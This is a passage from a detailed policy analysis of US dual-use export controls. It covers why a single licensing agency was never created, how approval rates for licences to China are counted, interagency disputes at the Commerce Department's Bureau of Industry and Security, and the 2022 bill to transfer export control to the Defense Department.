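Howard Berman, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the reform in general but doubted this part of it. Playing devil's advocate, he suggested that the overlap among departments provided checks and balances. Commerce focused on the country's technological edge, State on foreign policy and Defense on the armed forces, and he asked how a single agency would preserve those views. Miller replied that the departments would still contribute to the difficult cases. Ellen Tauscher, the Under Secretary of State for arms control, agreed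 that redundancy was important but distinguished it from "stovepipes", meaning offices that work in isolation.

Miller's answer depended on the agency's staff recognising which cases were difficult. If they sent the departments only the applications they found hard, they could repeat the mistake of the Commerce officer who cleared the Hughes report alone. Giving the departments a right to see every sensitive application would guard against that, but it would also bring back some of the delay the agency was supposed to end.

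Other members worried more about looser controls than about the agency itself. Representative Howard McKeon, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, said in 2010 that any change must bring "greater protection and monitoring of key defense items". At the 2011 hearing, Representative Ed Royce called both Commerce and State naive about China. The new agency would draw its staff from those two departments, so critics who distrusted both had little reason to expect better judgement from it.

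### Why the agency was never created

The President needed Congress to authorise a combined list and a new agency, because the two existing lists were based on different laws. The law for dual-use items, the Export Administration Act of 1979, had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept its rules in force under emergency powers. Congress also had to make the penalties uniform and provide funding.

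Several committees could claim jurisdiction over such a bill, which the law firm WilmerHale listed in 2010 as one of the main obstacles. Congress had already failed to renew even the dual-use law alone. The Senate passed a bill in September 2001, and the House committees on international relations and armed services worked on another version, but the full House never acted on it. The administration also had to give the foreign affairs committees of both chambers 30 days' notice before removing any item from the arms list, so the same members were reviewing the first two phases while the administration sought their help with the third.

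Support was weak from the beginning. In 2010 Berman, then chair of the House committee, was writing his own replacement for the dual-use law and promised only to consider a full merger carefully. On the day of Jones's announcement, the Export Law Blog's *Congress May Nix Single Export Agency* (2010) reported a congressional source's view that the prospects for legislation were "Not good". After the majority changed, any bill to create the agency had to pass through Ros-Lehtinen's committee, as WTTL's *Ros-Lehtinen Questions Export Control Reforms* (2011) noted. She introduced a bill that would have renewed the old dual-use law through 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System* (2012). The Arms Control Association's *House Takes Up Export Reform Debate* reported that Berman introduced his replacement on 26 May 2011, two weeks after the hearing.

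Miller told the committee that a single agency made sense only once there was a single list, and the administration focused on rewriting the lists. It planned to sort every item into tiers but postponed this because sorting them would have delayed the new lists. The lists never merged, so Miller's condition for the agency was never met. Ros-Lehtinen's opposition would have made a bill hard to pass, but the administration did not submit a detailed design to Congress for a vote.

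| Reform | What completing it required | Position by January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Single control list | A law | Two lists, rewritten to separate military from dual-use items more clearly |
| Single licensing agency | A law | No specific proposal |
| Single enforcement coordination agency | A law | A coordination centre, which Obama created by executive order in November 2010 |
| Single computer system | Mainly money | Commerce, State and Defense using a system that Defense had developed |

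The administration achieved a good deal through regulation. In 2011 BIS created a licence exception for shipments of many controlled items to 44 countries. Its head, Eric Hirschhorn, expected this to remove the need for about 3,000 low-risk licences a year. The administration also combined the departments' lists of suspect buyers into one of more than 24,000 names. From 2013 it moved many less sensitive military items, and later some satellites, to Commerce's list. These military items still needed a licence for every country except Canada, though some licence exceptions applied.

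The reform therefore gave Commerce more to license, although the original plan would have taken licensing away from it. BIS reported in its budget request for 2017 that these transfers had increased the burden on its licensing and enforcement staff. Critics who believed Commerce approved too many exports now had more reason to object. When Congress replaced the lapsed dual-use law with ECRA in 2018, it left licensing at Commerce.

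### How independent the agency could be

In Jones's announcement, "independent" meant separate from the existing departments, not from the President. The President would have chosen the agency's leaders, received the board's reports, and been able to dismiss any Secretary on the board. Garn's 1983 bill was similar in that it would have given the agency's director a seat on the National Security Council, which the President chairs.

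Such an agency would still have weakened the Secretary of Commerce, who would have become one member of a board instead of supervising the head of the licensing bureau. That is a gain if the Secretary's interest in sales is the main source of bias. But other departments want sales too. Gates, whose department had the strongest reputation for refusing licences, complained of having to explain to allied ministers why equipment they had paid for was late. A Secretary of State may want a licence approved to please a foreign government. With a board, pressure to approve licences would come from several departments, for different reasons.

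The agency would also have needed technical advice from industry. At the 2011 hearing, Representative Ted Deutch asked whether BIS could find technical advisers without an economic interest in the result, because large corporations often filled its advisory committees. Hirschhorn answered that those companies often had the most advanced technology, and that BIS was trying to recruit smaller firms. An independent agency could have written stricter conflict-of-interest rules, but it would still have needed advice from much the same engineers.

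Congress would have influence over the agency through its budget. A small agency outside a large department might struggle to win funds, although BIS has been short of staff even within Commerce. Charging exporters fees would make the agency less dependent on Congress, but if it relied on a fee for each licence, it would lose income whenever it discouraged applications.

Until 2026 Congress might have tried to protect the agency's leaders from dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court had allowed such protection for members of certain commissions. The President could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, for example, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired one member, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without citing any of these grounds. The court upheld the firing by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, as NPR's *Supreme Court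 cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it." The ruling affects about two dozen agencies led by several members, according to Schonfeld's *Supreme Court strengthens Trump's firing power at independent agencies* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling gave the President a power that neither Congress nor the Constitution had granted. The court made an exception for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026). An export licensing agency would struggle to claim the same exception, because granting and refusing permits is much more like an ordinary regulator's work than a central bank's.

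Congress could still create a separate agency with several members and fixed terms, but a president could now dismiss a member who refused a licence the White House wanted or granted one it opposed. BIS wrote a firearms rule in 2024 and withdrew it in 2025, and such an agency could have done the same once a new president had replaced its leaders. Even under the old precedent, protecting members from dismissal would have made little difference if disputed licences still went to the President for a final decision, as they do under the present rules.

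Some protection would remain, because a president who removes the head of a separate agency does so in public and the Senate can question the successor, whereas a Commerce Secretary can privately steer a bureau within the department. But an agency head who expects to be fired may also yield to pressure privately.

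## Licences for China and what the approval rates show

Critics of Commerce had long argued mainly from particular cases, such as the dual-use sales to Iraq and the Hughes report on a failed launch. In August 2022, the Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Approves Nearly All Tech Exports to China, Data Shows* (2022) gave them an overall approval rate, reporting that the department had approved 94 per cent, or 2,652, of the applications to export technology to China in 2020. The rate for 2021 was 88 per cent, though the method of compiling the data had changed. The United States exported $125 billion to China in 2020, and officials required a licence for less than half of one per cent of it.

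Steve Coonen, formerly the Pentagon's top analyst of export controls on China, saw the high approval rate for technology with potential military uses as evidence of a significant policy failure. Commerce replied that it made these decisions with Defense, State and Energy, according to the article excerpt on Slashdot (2022). Within three months, a House bill to move export control to the Defense Department cited the findings, according to WorldECR's *Commerce 'inept' at reconciling security and trade needs* (2022).

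### Counting the applications

BIS can approve an application, deny it or return it without action, and the approval rate depends heavily on whether an analyst counts the returned applications. The bureau returns an application when, for example, the exporter withdraws it, leaves out documents or turns out not to need a licence, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023). The 94 per cent figure evidently excludes these cases. *BIS Best Data Practices Part 1*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that including them lowers the average approval rate for the fiscal years 2018 to 2022 from 93 to 73 per cent.

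Official counts that include returned applications are close to CSET's. They appear in an audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), and in testimony by two senior Commerce officials. Reuters' *US approved 70 per cent of export licence applications from China* and Shepardson's *US closely scrutinizing export requests to China* (2023) cover the testimony.

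| Period and source | Applications for China | Approved | Returned applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, The Wall Street Journal | About 2,800 | 94% | Left out |
| 2021, The Wall Street Journal | Not given | 88% | Left out |
| Fiscal 2018–2022, CSET | Not given | 73% on average | Included |
| Fiscal 2018–2022, Inspector General | 24,048 | 74% | Included |
| Fiscal 2022, Reuters | Not given | 69.9% | Included |
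| Calendar 2022, Shepardson | 5,064 | About 74% | Included |

Both methods can mislead because applications are returned for different reasons. An exporter may withdraw an application after hearing that it will fail, which makes the return effectively a refusal, or BIS may return one because a licence exception covers the goods, in which case the exporter can ship them anyway. A fair rate would separate returned applications by reason, but these totals do not. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices Part 2* pointed out that BIS did not include Hong Kong in its China figures until 2022, so comparisons between years also need care.

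More recent figures give less detail on China. As of April 2024, the newest China report in the *Annual Country Licensing and Trade Analysis* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered 2022. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives no approval rate for China. It reports about 30,500 applications worldwide in calendar 2025, with an average processing time of 62 days, up from 60 in 2024. The last detailed worldwide breakdown is in the fiscal 2023 report, when 85 per cent of 37,943 applications were approved, 13 per cent were returned and 2 per cent were denied.

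### Companies on the Entity List

Approvals for Chinese companies on the Entity List drew the sharpest criticism, because the government had already judged these buyers a risk. In the first quarter of 2022, BIS decided 242 applications involving them. It approved 192, worth more than $23 billion, denied 19 and returned 31, as Freifeld reported in *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (2023).

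BIS later released totals for 2018 to 2023 in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024). In that period, it and the other departments reviewed 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the list and approved 2,641, or 67 per cent. They approved applications worth about $335 billion and denied, revoked or returned applications worth $545 billion, so the approval rate by value was less than 40 per cent.

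The dollar figures are a poor measure of trade. BIS approved $222 billion of these applications in 2021, yet all licensed exports of controlled goods from the United States to China that year came to $1.5 billion, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024). A licence usually lasts four years, exporters estimate in advance what they might sell, and many never use the full amount. The approvals also covered foreign-made goods, which do not count as American exports. The government brought such goods under US control in August 2020, when it extended its rules for the telecoms company Huawei to products made abroad with American technology.

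The number of new licences for companies on the Entity List fell sharply after the change of administration. BIS granted only 16 from April to December 2025, mostly for unusual situations such as closing down operations in a sanctioned country. It accused the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" more than 2,100 such licences, most of them for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. BIS's earlier leadership had attributed many of the approvals to policies set for those two companies in 2019 and 2020, during Trump's first term. BIS did not report how many applications it received in those nine months of 2025, so the approval rate is unknown. The small number of licences still suggests that the bureau could become much stricter with these buyers while remaining part of the Commerce Department.

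### What the critics concluded

The Republican majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee made the critics' case most fully in a review of BIS. Michael McCaul, the committee's chairman, concluded that BIS had allowed a "virtually unrestricted flow" of American technology to companies under Communist Party control, according to the committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023).

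The staff also reported that in 2020 nearly 98 per cent of exports to China of items on Commerce's control list went without a licence. By August 2021 the government was approving more than 95 per cent of requests to transfer technology controlled for national security reasons. In 2020 BIS denied only three of 482 licences to share controlled technology with Chinese nationals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

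The committee argued mainly that a Chinese buyer's promises offer little assurance, because China's policy of military-civil fusion lets the state divert useful technology from any private company to the armed forces. The staff therefore wanted officials to presume that anything sold to a Chinese buyer would be diverted, and they took the approval rates as a sign that BIS was presuming the opposite. Coonen, who had spent nearly 14 years at DTSA, the Pentagon's licence-review office, agreed. In a May 2023 report he wrote that the controls were "completely failing" and proposed refusing licences by default for items controlled on national security grounds, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Completely Failing to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023).

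This argument is more about China policy than about Commerce. Anyone who believes that all militarily useful goods will reach the Chinese armed forces will consider almost every approval a mistake, including the many that Defense supported.

The committee relied on testimony to connect the mistakes to Commerce. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, told it that the bureau saw itself "more as an export promotion agency" than as a national security regulator. Many current and former officers told the staff that BIS struggled with its security mission because its parent department exists to increase exports. People who have worked in the bureau are well placed to notice its habits, but the staff did not name most of them, and their accounts do not show which licences another department would have refused.

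### What officials replied

William Reinsch, who had run export controls at Commerce in the 1990s, answered the Journal in CSIS's *The Rant Continues*. He wrote that the approval rate had stayed near 90 per cent for at least 30 years because companies do not apply when they know they will be refused. He also pointed out that the Trump administration, whose former officials were now among the main critics, had made the 2020 decisions, and that rejections had risen by 197 per cent in 2021. Trump himself had ordered that licences be granted for sales to Huawei.

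BIS made a similar case in its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee Document* (2023). It said that it publishes its policy for each company on the Entity List, so exporters can judge their chances before applying, and that a listed company may be only an intermediary that never receives the goods. It also said that all four departments had reviewed every licence in the figures for early 2022, and that most of these licences covered low-technology goods or others that raised no significant security concern. It is hard for outsiders to check this last claim, because the committee's chart showed that 115 of the 192 approved licences included controlled technology but did not show how sensitive that technology was.

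Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, told Congress that approvals for China were "not loopholes". Shepardson reported that applications for China took about 77 days on average, compared with about 40 for all countries. Longer reviews suggest more scrutiny, though a department can still be too lenient after months of review.

CSET also drew a comparison with the State Department, whose arms export office denied only 0.7 per cent of applications in fiscal 2021 and approved 81 per cent. A department without Commerce's conflicting roles can therefore also have a low refusal rate. But State's figures cover all destinations, and few companies would apply to export weapons to China, which is under an American arms embargo.

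### Two agencies with the same approval rate

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading approval rates can be when companies choose which sales to apply for. Suppose companies have 1,000 possible sales to a rival country each year, of which 200 would help its military. A strict agency would allow 450 of the sales and a lenient one 810. Companies know roughly what each agency allows and apply only when they expect approval, but they misjudge one application in ten and are refused.

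| Invented figures | Strict agency | Lenient agency |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sales | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications | 500 | 900 |
| Approved | 450 | 810 |
| Refused | 50 | 90 |
| **Approval rate** | **90%** | **90%** |
| Approved sales that help the rival's military | 5 | 110 |
| Harmless sales that do not happen | 355 | 100 |

The lenient agency lets through 22 times as many dangerous sales as the strict one, but exporters lose far more harmless business under the strict agency. Neither difference affects the approval rate, because the strict agency mainly affects companies that never apply.

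Suppose the lenient agency suddenly becomes strict. Companies still submit 900 applications, but the agency approves only 450, and the approval rate drops to 50 per cent. Once companies learn the new policy, they stop submitting hopeless applications, and the rate returns to 90 per cent. A sudden change in the rate is therefore better evidence of a change in policy than a steady high rate is of leniency. The jump in rejections in 2021 fits this pattern, although a change in what companies applied for could also have caused it.

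Self-selection does not rule out bias at Commerce either. The approval rate has stayed near 90 per cent for 30 years, as one would expect if applicants know how the agency decides, whether it is fair or biased.

Tighter controls can even raise the approval rate. Between 2018 and 2023 the number of Chinese companies, institutions and people on the Entity List rose from 218 to 787, and applications involving them rose from 5 in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021. Many covered ordinary goods that had never needed a licence, such as the exercise equipment and office furniture that BIS approved for Huawei. Each such approval raises the rate, even though the government has more control over the trade than before.

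The count also doesn't separate licences with conditions from those without. A licence that limits what a buyer may do with a machine counts as one full approval, even if Defense agreed to it only because of those limits.

The rate also leaves out goods that need no licence. According to the House committee, BIS did not control exports to China of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, before October 2022. If Commerce's interest in sales affects what goes on the control list, the effect will not appear in any count of applications. The committee's staff reported complaints that BIS officials routinely ignored other departments' advice on whether an item was controlled. Those departments have no formal way to dispute a classification, although they can formally dispute a licence decision.

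### When the other departments objected

Disagreements between departments are more useful evidence. If Commerce's duty to promote exports makes it more lenient, its officials should favour approval much more often than refusal when they disagree with Defense, State or Energy about a licence.

Open disputes are rare. In fiscal 2021, fewer than 1 per cent of more than 41,000 applications reached the Operating Committee, where the Commerce chair decides. The House committee obtained three years of figures on the chair's decisions, but they are not limited to China.

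| Fiscal year | Cases | Decided without consensus | Approved / denied / returned | Decided against the majority | Appealed to the Advisory Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 336 | 112 | 66 / 46 / 0 | 18 | 17 |
| 2018 | 326 | 121 | 66 / 48 / 6 | 19 | 26 |
| 2019 | 380 | 179 | 123 / 47 / 9 | 23 | 18 |

Over the three years the chair decided 412 cases without consensus, approving about 62 per cent and denying 34 per cent. The chair denied a far larger share of disputed licences than BIS did of ordinary ones, which suggests that approval was not automatic. But the share of approvals rose from 59 per cent in 2017 to 69 per cent in 2019, as the number of disputed decisions grew by 60 per cent.

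In 60 cases the chair went against the majority of the departments. The House staff feared that Commerce was abusing its position to override the others. These 60 decisions are the closest thing in the public record to a direct test of that charge, but the committee did not report how many were approvals. If nearly all were, Commerce was regularly overruling the security departments in favour of exporters, whereas an even split would make the charge much weaker. BIS decides some 38,000 applications a year, so 60 is also a small number, though a few licences for the most sensitive technology could matter more than thousands of routine ones.

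More recent figures are less detailed. In fiscal 2023 the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, far more than in 2019, and 45 went on to the Advisory Committee. BIS did not say who won these appeals. If Commerce repeatedly lost them, that would suggest its first decisions were out of line with the rest of the government.

A low number of objections is weak evidence of agreement. Officials choose which decisions to dispute, much as companies choose which applications to submit, and a reviewer who expects to lose may not object. The House staff also argued that five days is too short to prepare the paperwork for an appeal on a complicated licence. Some objections, however, do not reflect real disagreement, as officials told GAO that they had at times recommended denial only to trigger the dispute process, which would give them information they lacked.

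Conditions agreed through the dispute process have sometimes been removed from licences. Among the complaints to GAO about removed conditions, Defense identified seven licences whose conditions the Operating Committee had already agreed. BIS acknowledged the removals in five of them. Defense discovered the changes only when it looked up the old licences as precedents for new ones. The problem may be an old one. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (1999) found that the dispute process gave other departments a meaningful chance to object, but that some licences were issued without meeting Defense's conditions.

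The security departments sometimes favour approval. The House staff described an application to export controlled technology to a company that was on the Entity List for its part in repression in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense supported the sale because it was unrelated to the reason for the listing. The licence was granted despite State's concerns.

The inspector general's 2024 audit describes a larger example. In October 2022 BIS introduced controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment but did not require American companies to get a licence before sharing the related technology with Chinese employees in the United States. Defense, State and Energy cleared the exemption, and the National Security Council took part in the discussions. They concluded that a licence requirement could harm American companies' innovation and technological lead. The auditors did not dispute that judgement,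 but they warned that BIS had no programme to test whether companies' own safeguards worked. Concern for American industry influenced this decision, and departments with no duty to promote exports shared that concern.

### What later checks found

The inspector general's office checked whether BIS had followed its own rules by reviewing 76 of the 17,801 licences for China that BIS approved in fiscal 2018 to 2022 and interviewing the officers who had handled them. It found none that broke the regulations. This is some evidence against the view that officials approve applications without proper scrutiny, but the sample was small. If one licence in 50 were improper, a simple random sample of 76 would still contain none about a fifth of the time. The audit also did not assess the rules themselves, and critics object to those as much as to how officials apply them.

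Visits to buyers could show whether approved goods stayed where they were supposed to, but such evidence is scarce in China. The House committee reported that American officers there made an average of 55 checks a year from 2016 to 2021, against roughly 4,000 active licences. Under a 2004 agreement with Beijing, they had to request a visit within 180 days of shipment, compared with up to five years in other countries. They could then wait more than 100 days for the visit, which gave a dishonest buyer time to hide that it had diverted the goods. China's co-operation improved after October 2022, when BIS warned that it could move companies to the Entity List if their government blocked checks. BIS reported that this cleared the backlog of checks.

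Worldwide, BIS made about 1,151 checks in fiscal 2022 and judged about 75 per cent favourable, according to Reuters's account of Estevez's testimony. It made 1,840 in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before shipment, but did not report how many were unfavourable or how many were in China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reports that more than a third of the arms export checks State closed in fiscal 2024 were unfavourable. A department that sends its inspectors to the most suspicious buyers will find more problems, so this rate does not show that State licenses exports more carelessly than BIS.

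A better test would compare licences that BIS approved over another department's objection with licences that all the departments supported. If goods from the first group were diverted much more often, Commerce was probably too lenient. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because the published totals do not show which checks involved disputed licences.

Congress has obtained more information about licences, some of which is not public. In 2024 BIS gave the House committee licensing data that it did not release to the public, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). A law of August 2025 now requires a yearly report to two congressional committees, with the first due in August 2026. The report must name the exporter and the buyer, describe the item, and give its value and BIS's decision, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025). It covers only buyers that are on the Entity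 List or a similar list of military users and are in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. These details allow members of Congress to distinguish applications for office furniture from those for chipmaking equipment. To learn whether Commerce overrode the other departments, they would also need each department's recommendation.

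## The 2022 bill to move export control to the Defense Department

Representatives Jim Banks, Rob Wittman and Greg Steube, all Republicans, took up the criticism of the approval rates in H.R. 9241, the Prioritizing National Security in Export Controls Act, which they introduced in the House on 28 October 2022. The bill would have moved export control entirely from Commerce to DTSA, the Defense Department office that already reviewed licence applications. The Obama administration had wanted a new agency under a board of several departments.

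### What the sponsors found

The bill's central finding was that Commerce had proved "inept" at reconciling national security with promoting exports to high-risk countries, especially China, according to WorldECR. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, similarly said that BIS had "struggled to reconcile" the two aims and that the dilemma was sharpest over China, the House Foreign Affairs Committee reported. The sponsors concluded that BIS should lose its authority because it had "manifestly been unable to resolve the conflict of interest".

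Three of the six findings concerned ECRA's requirement that Commerce tighten controls on emerging and foundational technologies, roughly meaning new technologies that may matter to national security and established ones on which others depend. The sponsors saw little progress since 2018 and no action on foundational technologies. In May 2022, they said, BIS had dropped "foundational" as a criterion, which they called defiance of Congress. The House committee later agreed that BIS had issued no controls on foundational technologies. It also reported that ECRA's required review of existing controls in light of China's military-civil fusion had apparently produced no new controls.

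These complaints are better evidence against BIS than the approval rates, because they concern a specific duty and don't depend on which licenses companies apply for. But they don't establish a motive. A bureau might avoid such controls to protect sales, or because it could not decide which widely used technologies were worth restricting when foreign companies also sold them.

Another finding, that the Entity List included 70 Chinese entities, was probably wrong as written, since the bureau's own counts were far higher. The sponsors may have meant a separate, shorter list of military end users, because they compared the 70 with tens of thousands of Chinese entities that might meet the criteria for military end-user restrictions. The findings also do not mention the controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment that BIS had issued earlier the same month. Republicans, including Michael McCaul,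 praised those controls, according to C4ISRNET's *GOP pushes tougher China dual use sanctions, cites lax enforcement* (2023).

### What would have moved

The bill would have moved all of Commerce's authority over export control, including enforcement, to the Defense Department, according to LegiList's *Prioritizing National Security in Export Controls Act of 2022*. The Defense Technology Security Administration would have had to write the regulations, decide tens of thousands of license applications a year, tell companies how the rules classified their products, check buyers abroad and investigate violations.

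How much money the bill would have moved is harder to work out. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *Congress Considers Legislation to Shift Export Control Jurisdiction* (2022) that 20 per cent of the funding allocated to Commerce would go to DTSA. Commerce had an annual operating budget of $12 billion in 2021, according to Gilman's *Department of Commerce*, a chapter of the conservative policy plan Project 2025. A fifth of that would have been about $2.4 billion, more than 12 times the budget of BIS. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported that senators in 2025 described $20 million in withheld funds as 10.5 per cent of the bureau's budget, which implies a total of about $190 million.

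The sponsors more likely meant a fifth of the export control budget. At the 2025 level, DTSA would have received about $38 million to take over work that cost BIS five times as much. Unless Congress made up the difference in the Defense budget, the new licensing office would have been much smaller than the one it replaced.

The bill also barred Commerce's members of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career managers, from transferring to DTSA to do this work. In the 1980s, by contrast, supporters of an independent agency had expected to staff it initially with people from Commerce. Banks and his colleagues evidently feared that managers would bring Commerce's habits with them. The ban did not cover engineers and licensing officers below that rank, although a fifth of the money would not have paid for many of them.

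The bill would also have changed Defense's role in reviewing licences. If Defense had inherited the chair of the Operating Committee, Commerce would have lost its advantage and Defense would have gained a similar one.

### What became of the bill

The bill was introduced 11 days before the midterm elections, and the House sent it to its committees on foreign affairs, armed services and appropriations the same day. ProPublica's *Prioritizing National Security in Export Controls Act of 2022* lists no later action, and The Lobby News' *Prioritizing National Security in Export Controls Act of 2022* lists only the original three sponsors. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2023, and no reintroduced version has been found.

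House Republicans kept considering a move for some months. McCaul had promised that if they won the House, his committee would study whether another agency should take over export control, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Foreign Affairs to Initiate Oversight Review of BIS* (2022). In January 2023 his staff were weighing a transfer to the Pentagon or another department, and one of them cited Banks's bill in comments to C4ISRNET. But McCaul called Commerce's leaders at the time "very security-minded", though he said the department usually cared more about industry.

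The committee's review concluded that the bureau's structure no longer worked and that goals such as export promotion should not undermine its security mission. One of the review's main recommendations, according to AJOT's *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs*, was to decide disputed licences by majority vote. Congress could make that change without moving export control to the Defense Department.

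Jim Banks, now a senator, has since pursued measures that leave BIS at Commerce. He led the Senate version of the 2025 law that requires yearly reports on licences. In March 2026 he called on Congress to pass the GAIN AI Act, which would limit shipments of powerful AI chips to China and other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). Two months later he pressed the bureau to replace what he called antiquated technology with commercial data and software, in *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026). He had blamed the conflict of interest in 2022, but in the letter he treats poor tools as an obstacle that Congress and the bureau could remove without a reorganisation.

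### The case for Defense

The Defense Department has no duty to find foreign customers for chip or machine-tool makers, and it would have to face any army their products helped to equip. DTSA already has staff who judge the military uses of civilian technology. If DTSA issued the licences, it would no longer depend on BIS to share information and keep agreed conditions in place.

Supporters of the move can also point to cases where BIS acted late. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that the bureau put Tianjin Phytium, a Chinese supercomputing company involved in weapons programmes, on the Entity List only after The Washington Post exposed the failure. BIS did not stop China's leading nuclear weapons laboratory from obtaining Intel and Nvidia chips, and it twice failed to prevent the use of American DNA equipment in Xinjiang.

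It is less clear that Defense would have done better. Defense could have proposed Phytium for the Entity List without controlling BIS. The laboratory obtained its chips even though the United States had banned their export to it since 1997. That was a failure of enforcement, and DTSA would have needed investigators and informants to prevent it, whatever its attitude to sales.

Morgan Lewis described a different advantage. The control list covers many products, but exceptions allow companies to ship most of them without a licence, so the government often does not know what they have sent. The list is also so detailed that it goes out of date quickly and adversaries can learn from it which technologies worry the United States. The firm expected Defense to identify sensitive items and analyse licences differently. Defense might well be more willing to abolish exceptions, but the faults are in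 the regulations, and Congress can order whichever department administers them to be stricter. A bill promoted by Representative Wagner, for example, would make officials refuse licences by default for items controlled on national security grounds if they are going to countries under an American arms embargo.

### The replies

JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade* questioned the motive for the bill on the principle of "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". More specific objections concern Defense's ability to do the job. BIS works mostly with civilian companies, which want to know whether a product needs a licence and how a new rule affects their contracts. DTSA gains some of the technical knowledge for this work by reviewing applications, but it gets little practice in writing rules for whole industries.

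Defense already has some familiarity with those rules, because BIS develops major controls with the other departments. Export control has also become more like Defense's own work. Kevin Wolf ran export administration at Commerce under President Obama. *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* contrasts older controls, which groups of countries had agreed on and which did not single out particular countries, with those since 2022, which respond to strategic threats from China and Russia. Designing the newer controls requires military judgement as well as knowledge of the market.

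The bureau's staff hold that market knowledge, and many of them might leave during a transfer. In April 2026 Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called deep technical expertise essential to effective export rules and blamed much of the trouble at BIS on its leaders' distrust of career staff. The bureau lost nearly 20 per cent of its staff to turnover, and the number of licences it processed fell by about a quarter, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. At the 2025 volume, that would be more than 7,000 fewer applications over a full year. Slower reviews contributed to the fall, so staff losses do not explain all of it. Still, BIS had this trouble without changing departments, and a transfer that excluded its senior managers would probably have caused more.

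Keeping BIS at Commerce does not guarantee good contact with industry either. Powers (2026) writes in *Mind the Gap* that by November 2026 the department was concentrating on enforcement and engaging less with companies. An office at Defense that published guidance and met exporters regularly could be easier to deal with than a Commerce bureau that did neither.

The direct costs of moving would include new computer systems, offices and security clearances, and lawyers' time to rewrite delegations of authority. No public cost estimate for H.R. 9241 is available. The 2025 dispute over $20 million suggests that the bureau has little money to spare. Six Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, warned that withholding that sum would impair essential enforcement. Even a $20 million transfer would use a tenth of the bureau's annual budget unless Congress paid for it separately.

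Allied governments might have reacted to the move in opposite ways, but the bill died too early to test this. The United States needs their help because companies in a few allied countries also supply technology that China requires to make advanced chips. An ally that trades heavily with China may find it harder to defend a control at home if the Pentagon wrote it. But a government that asks its own companies to give up sales may suspect Commerce of protecting their American competitors, and a request from Defense would look less self-interested.

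Critics of the move also fear that Defense would restrict exports too much. Its officials would be blamed if a rival used American technology in a weapon, but would seldom hear from a company that lost a harmless order. This would give them a reason to refuse doubtful licence applications, just as Commerce has a reason to approve them.

Yet Defense has been less strict than its reputation suggests. It helped clear the 2022 exemption for Chinese employees of American chip companies, and Gates had campaigned for easier exports to allies. The department buys from large companies that want foreign orders, and it manages sales of American weapons to foreign governments. Foreign revenue can keep a supplier's factory open between Pentagon contracts. Defense might therefore favour an export that helps one of its contractors, or resist one that gives a foreign competitor a useful component. There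 is no evidence that these interests decide DTSA's recommendations now, but they would matter more if DTSA had the final say on ordinary licences.

### State, Treasury and the Trade Representative

Representative Brad Sherman proposed in 2010 to put the new licensing agency in the State Department. Project 2025 suggested the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements for the President. No formal proposal to move the bureau to Treasury is known, but the department is a plausible host because it already enforces financial sanctions and has recently helped write chip controls.

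| Possible host | Who proposed it | Present work on export control | Interest of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Banks, Wittman and Steube, 2022 | Reviews licences and votes on the Entity List | Military advantage and the health of defence suppliers |
| State | Sherman, 2010, for a combined agency | Licenses arms, reviews dual-use licences and votes on the Entity List | Relations with foreign governments |
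| Treasury | None identified | Enforces sanctions and votes on some Entity List cases | Financial stability, revenue and economic talks |
| USTR | Gilman, for parts of BIS | No regular vote on licences or the Entity List | Trade agreements and access to foreign markets |

Moving dual-use licensing to State would come closest to creating a single licensing agency, because State's arms export office could work beside the dual-use staff and share their files. State already influences some of Commerce's most important decisions. In February 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing that his department and State had worked out the licence terms for Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

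Diplomats may want a licence approved for reasons unrelated to American industry, such as rewarding a partner or smoothing a visit, and may want one refused to punish a government for an unrelated offence. The State Department's waivers of review for some firearms exports also suggest that it can neglect risky sales even without an export promotion agency in the same department. Sherman saw State as a midpoint between Commerce and Defense, which is reasonable if the only bias that matters is for or against sales.

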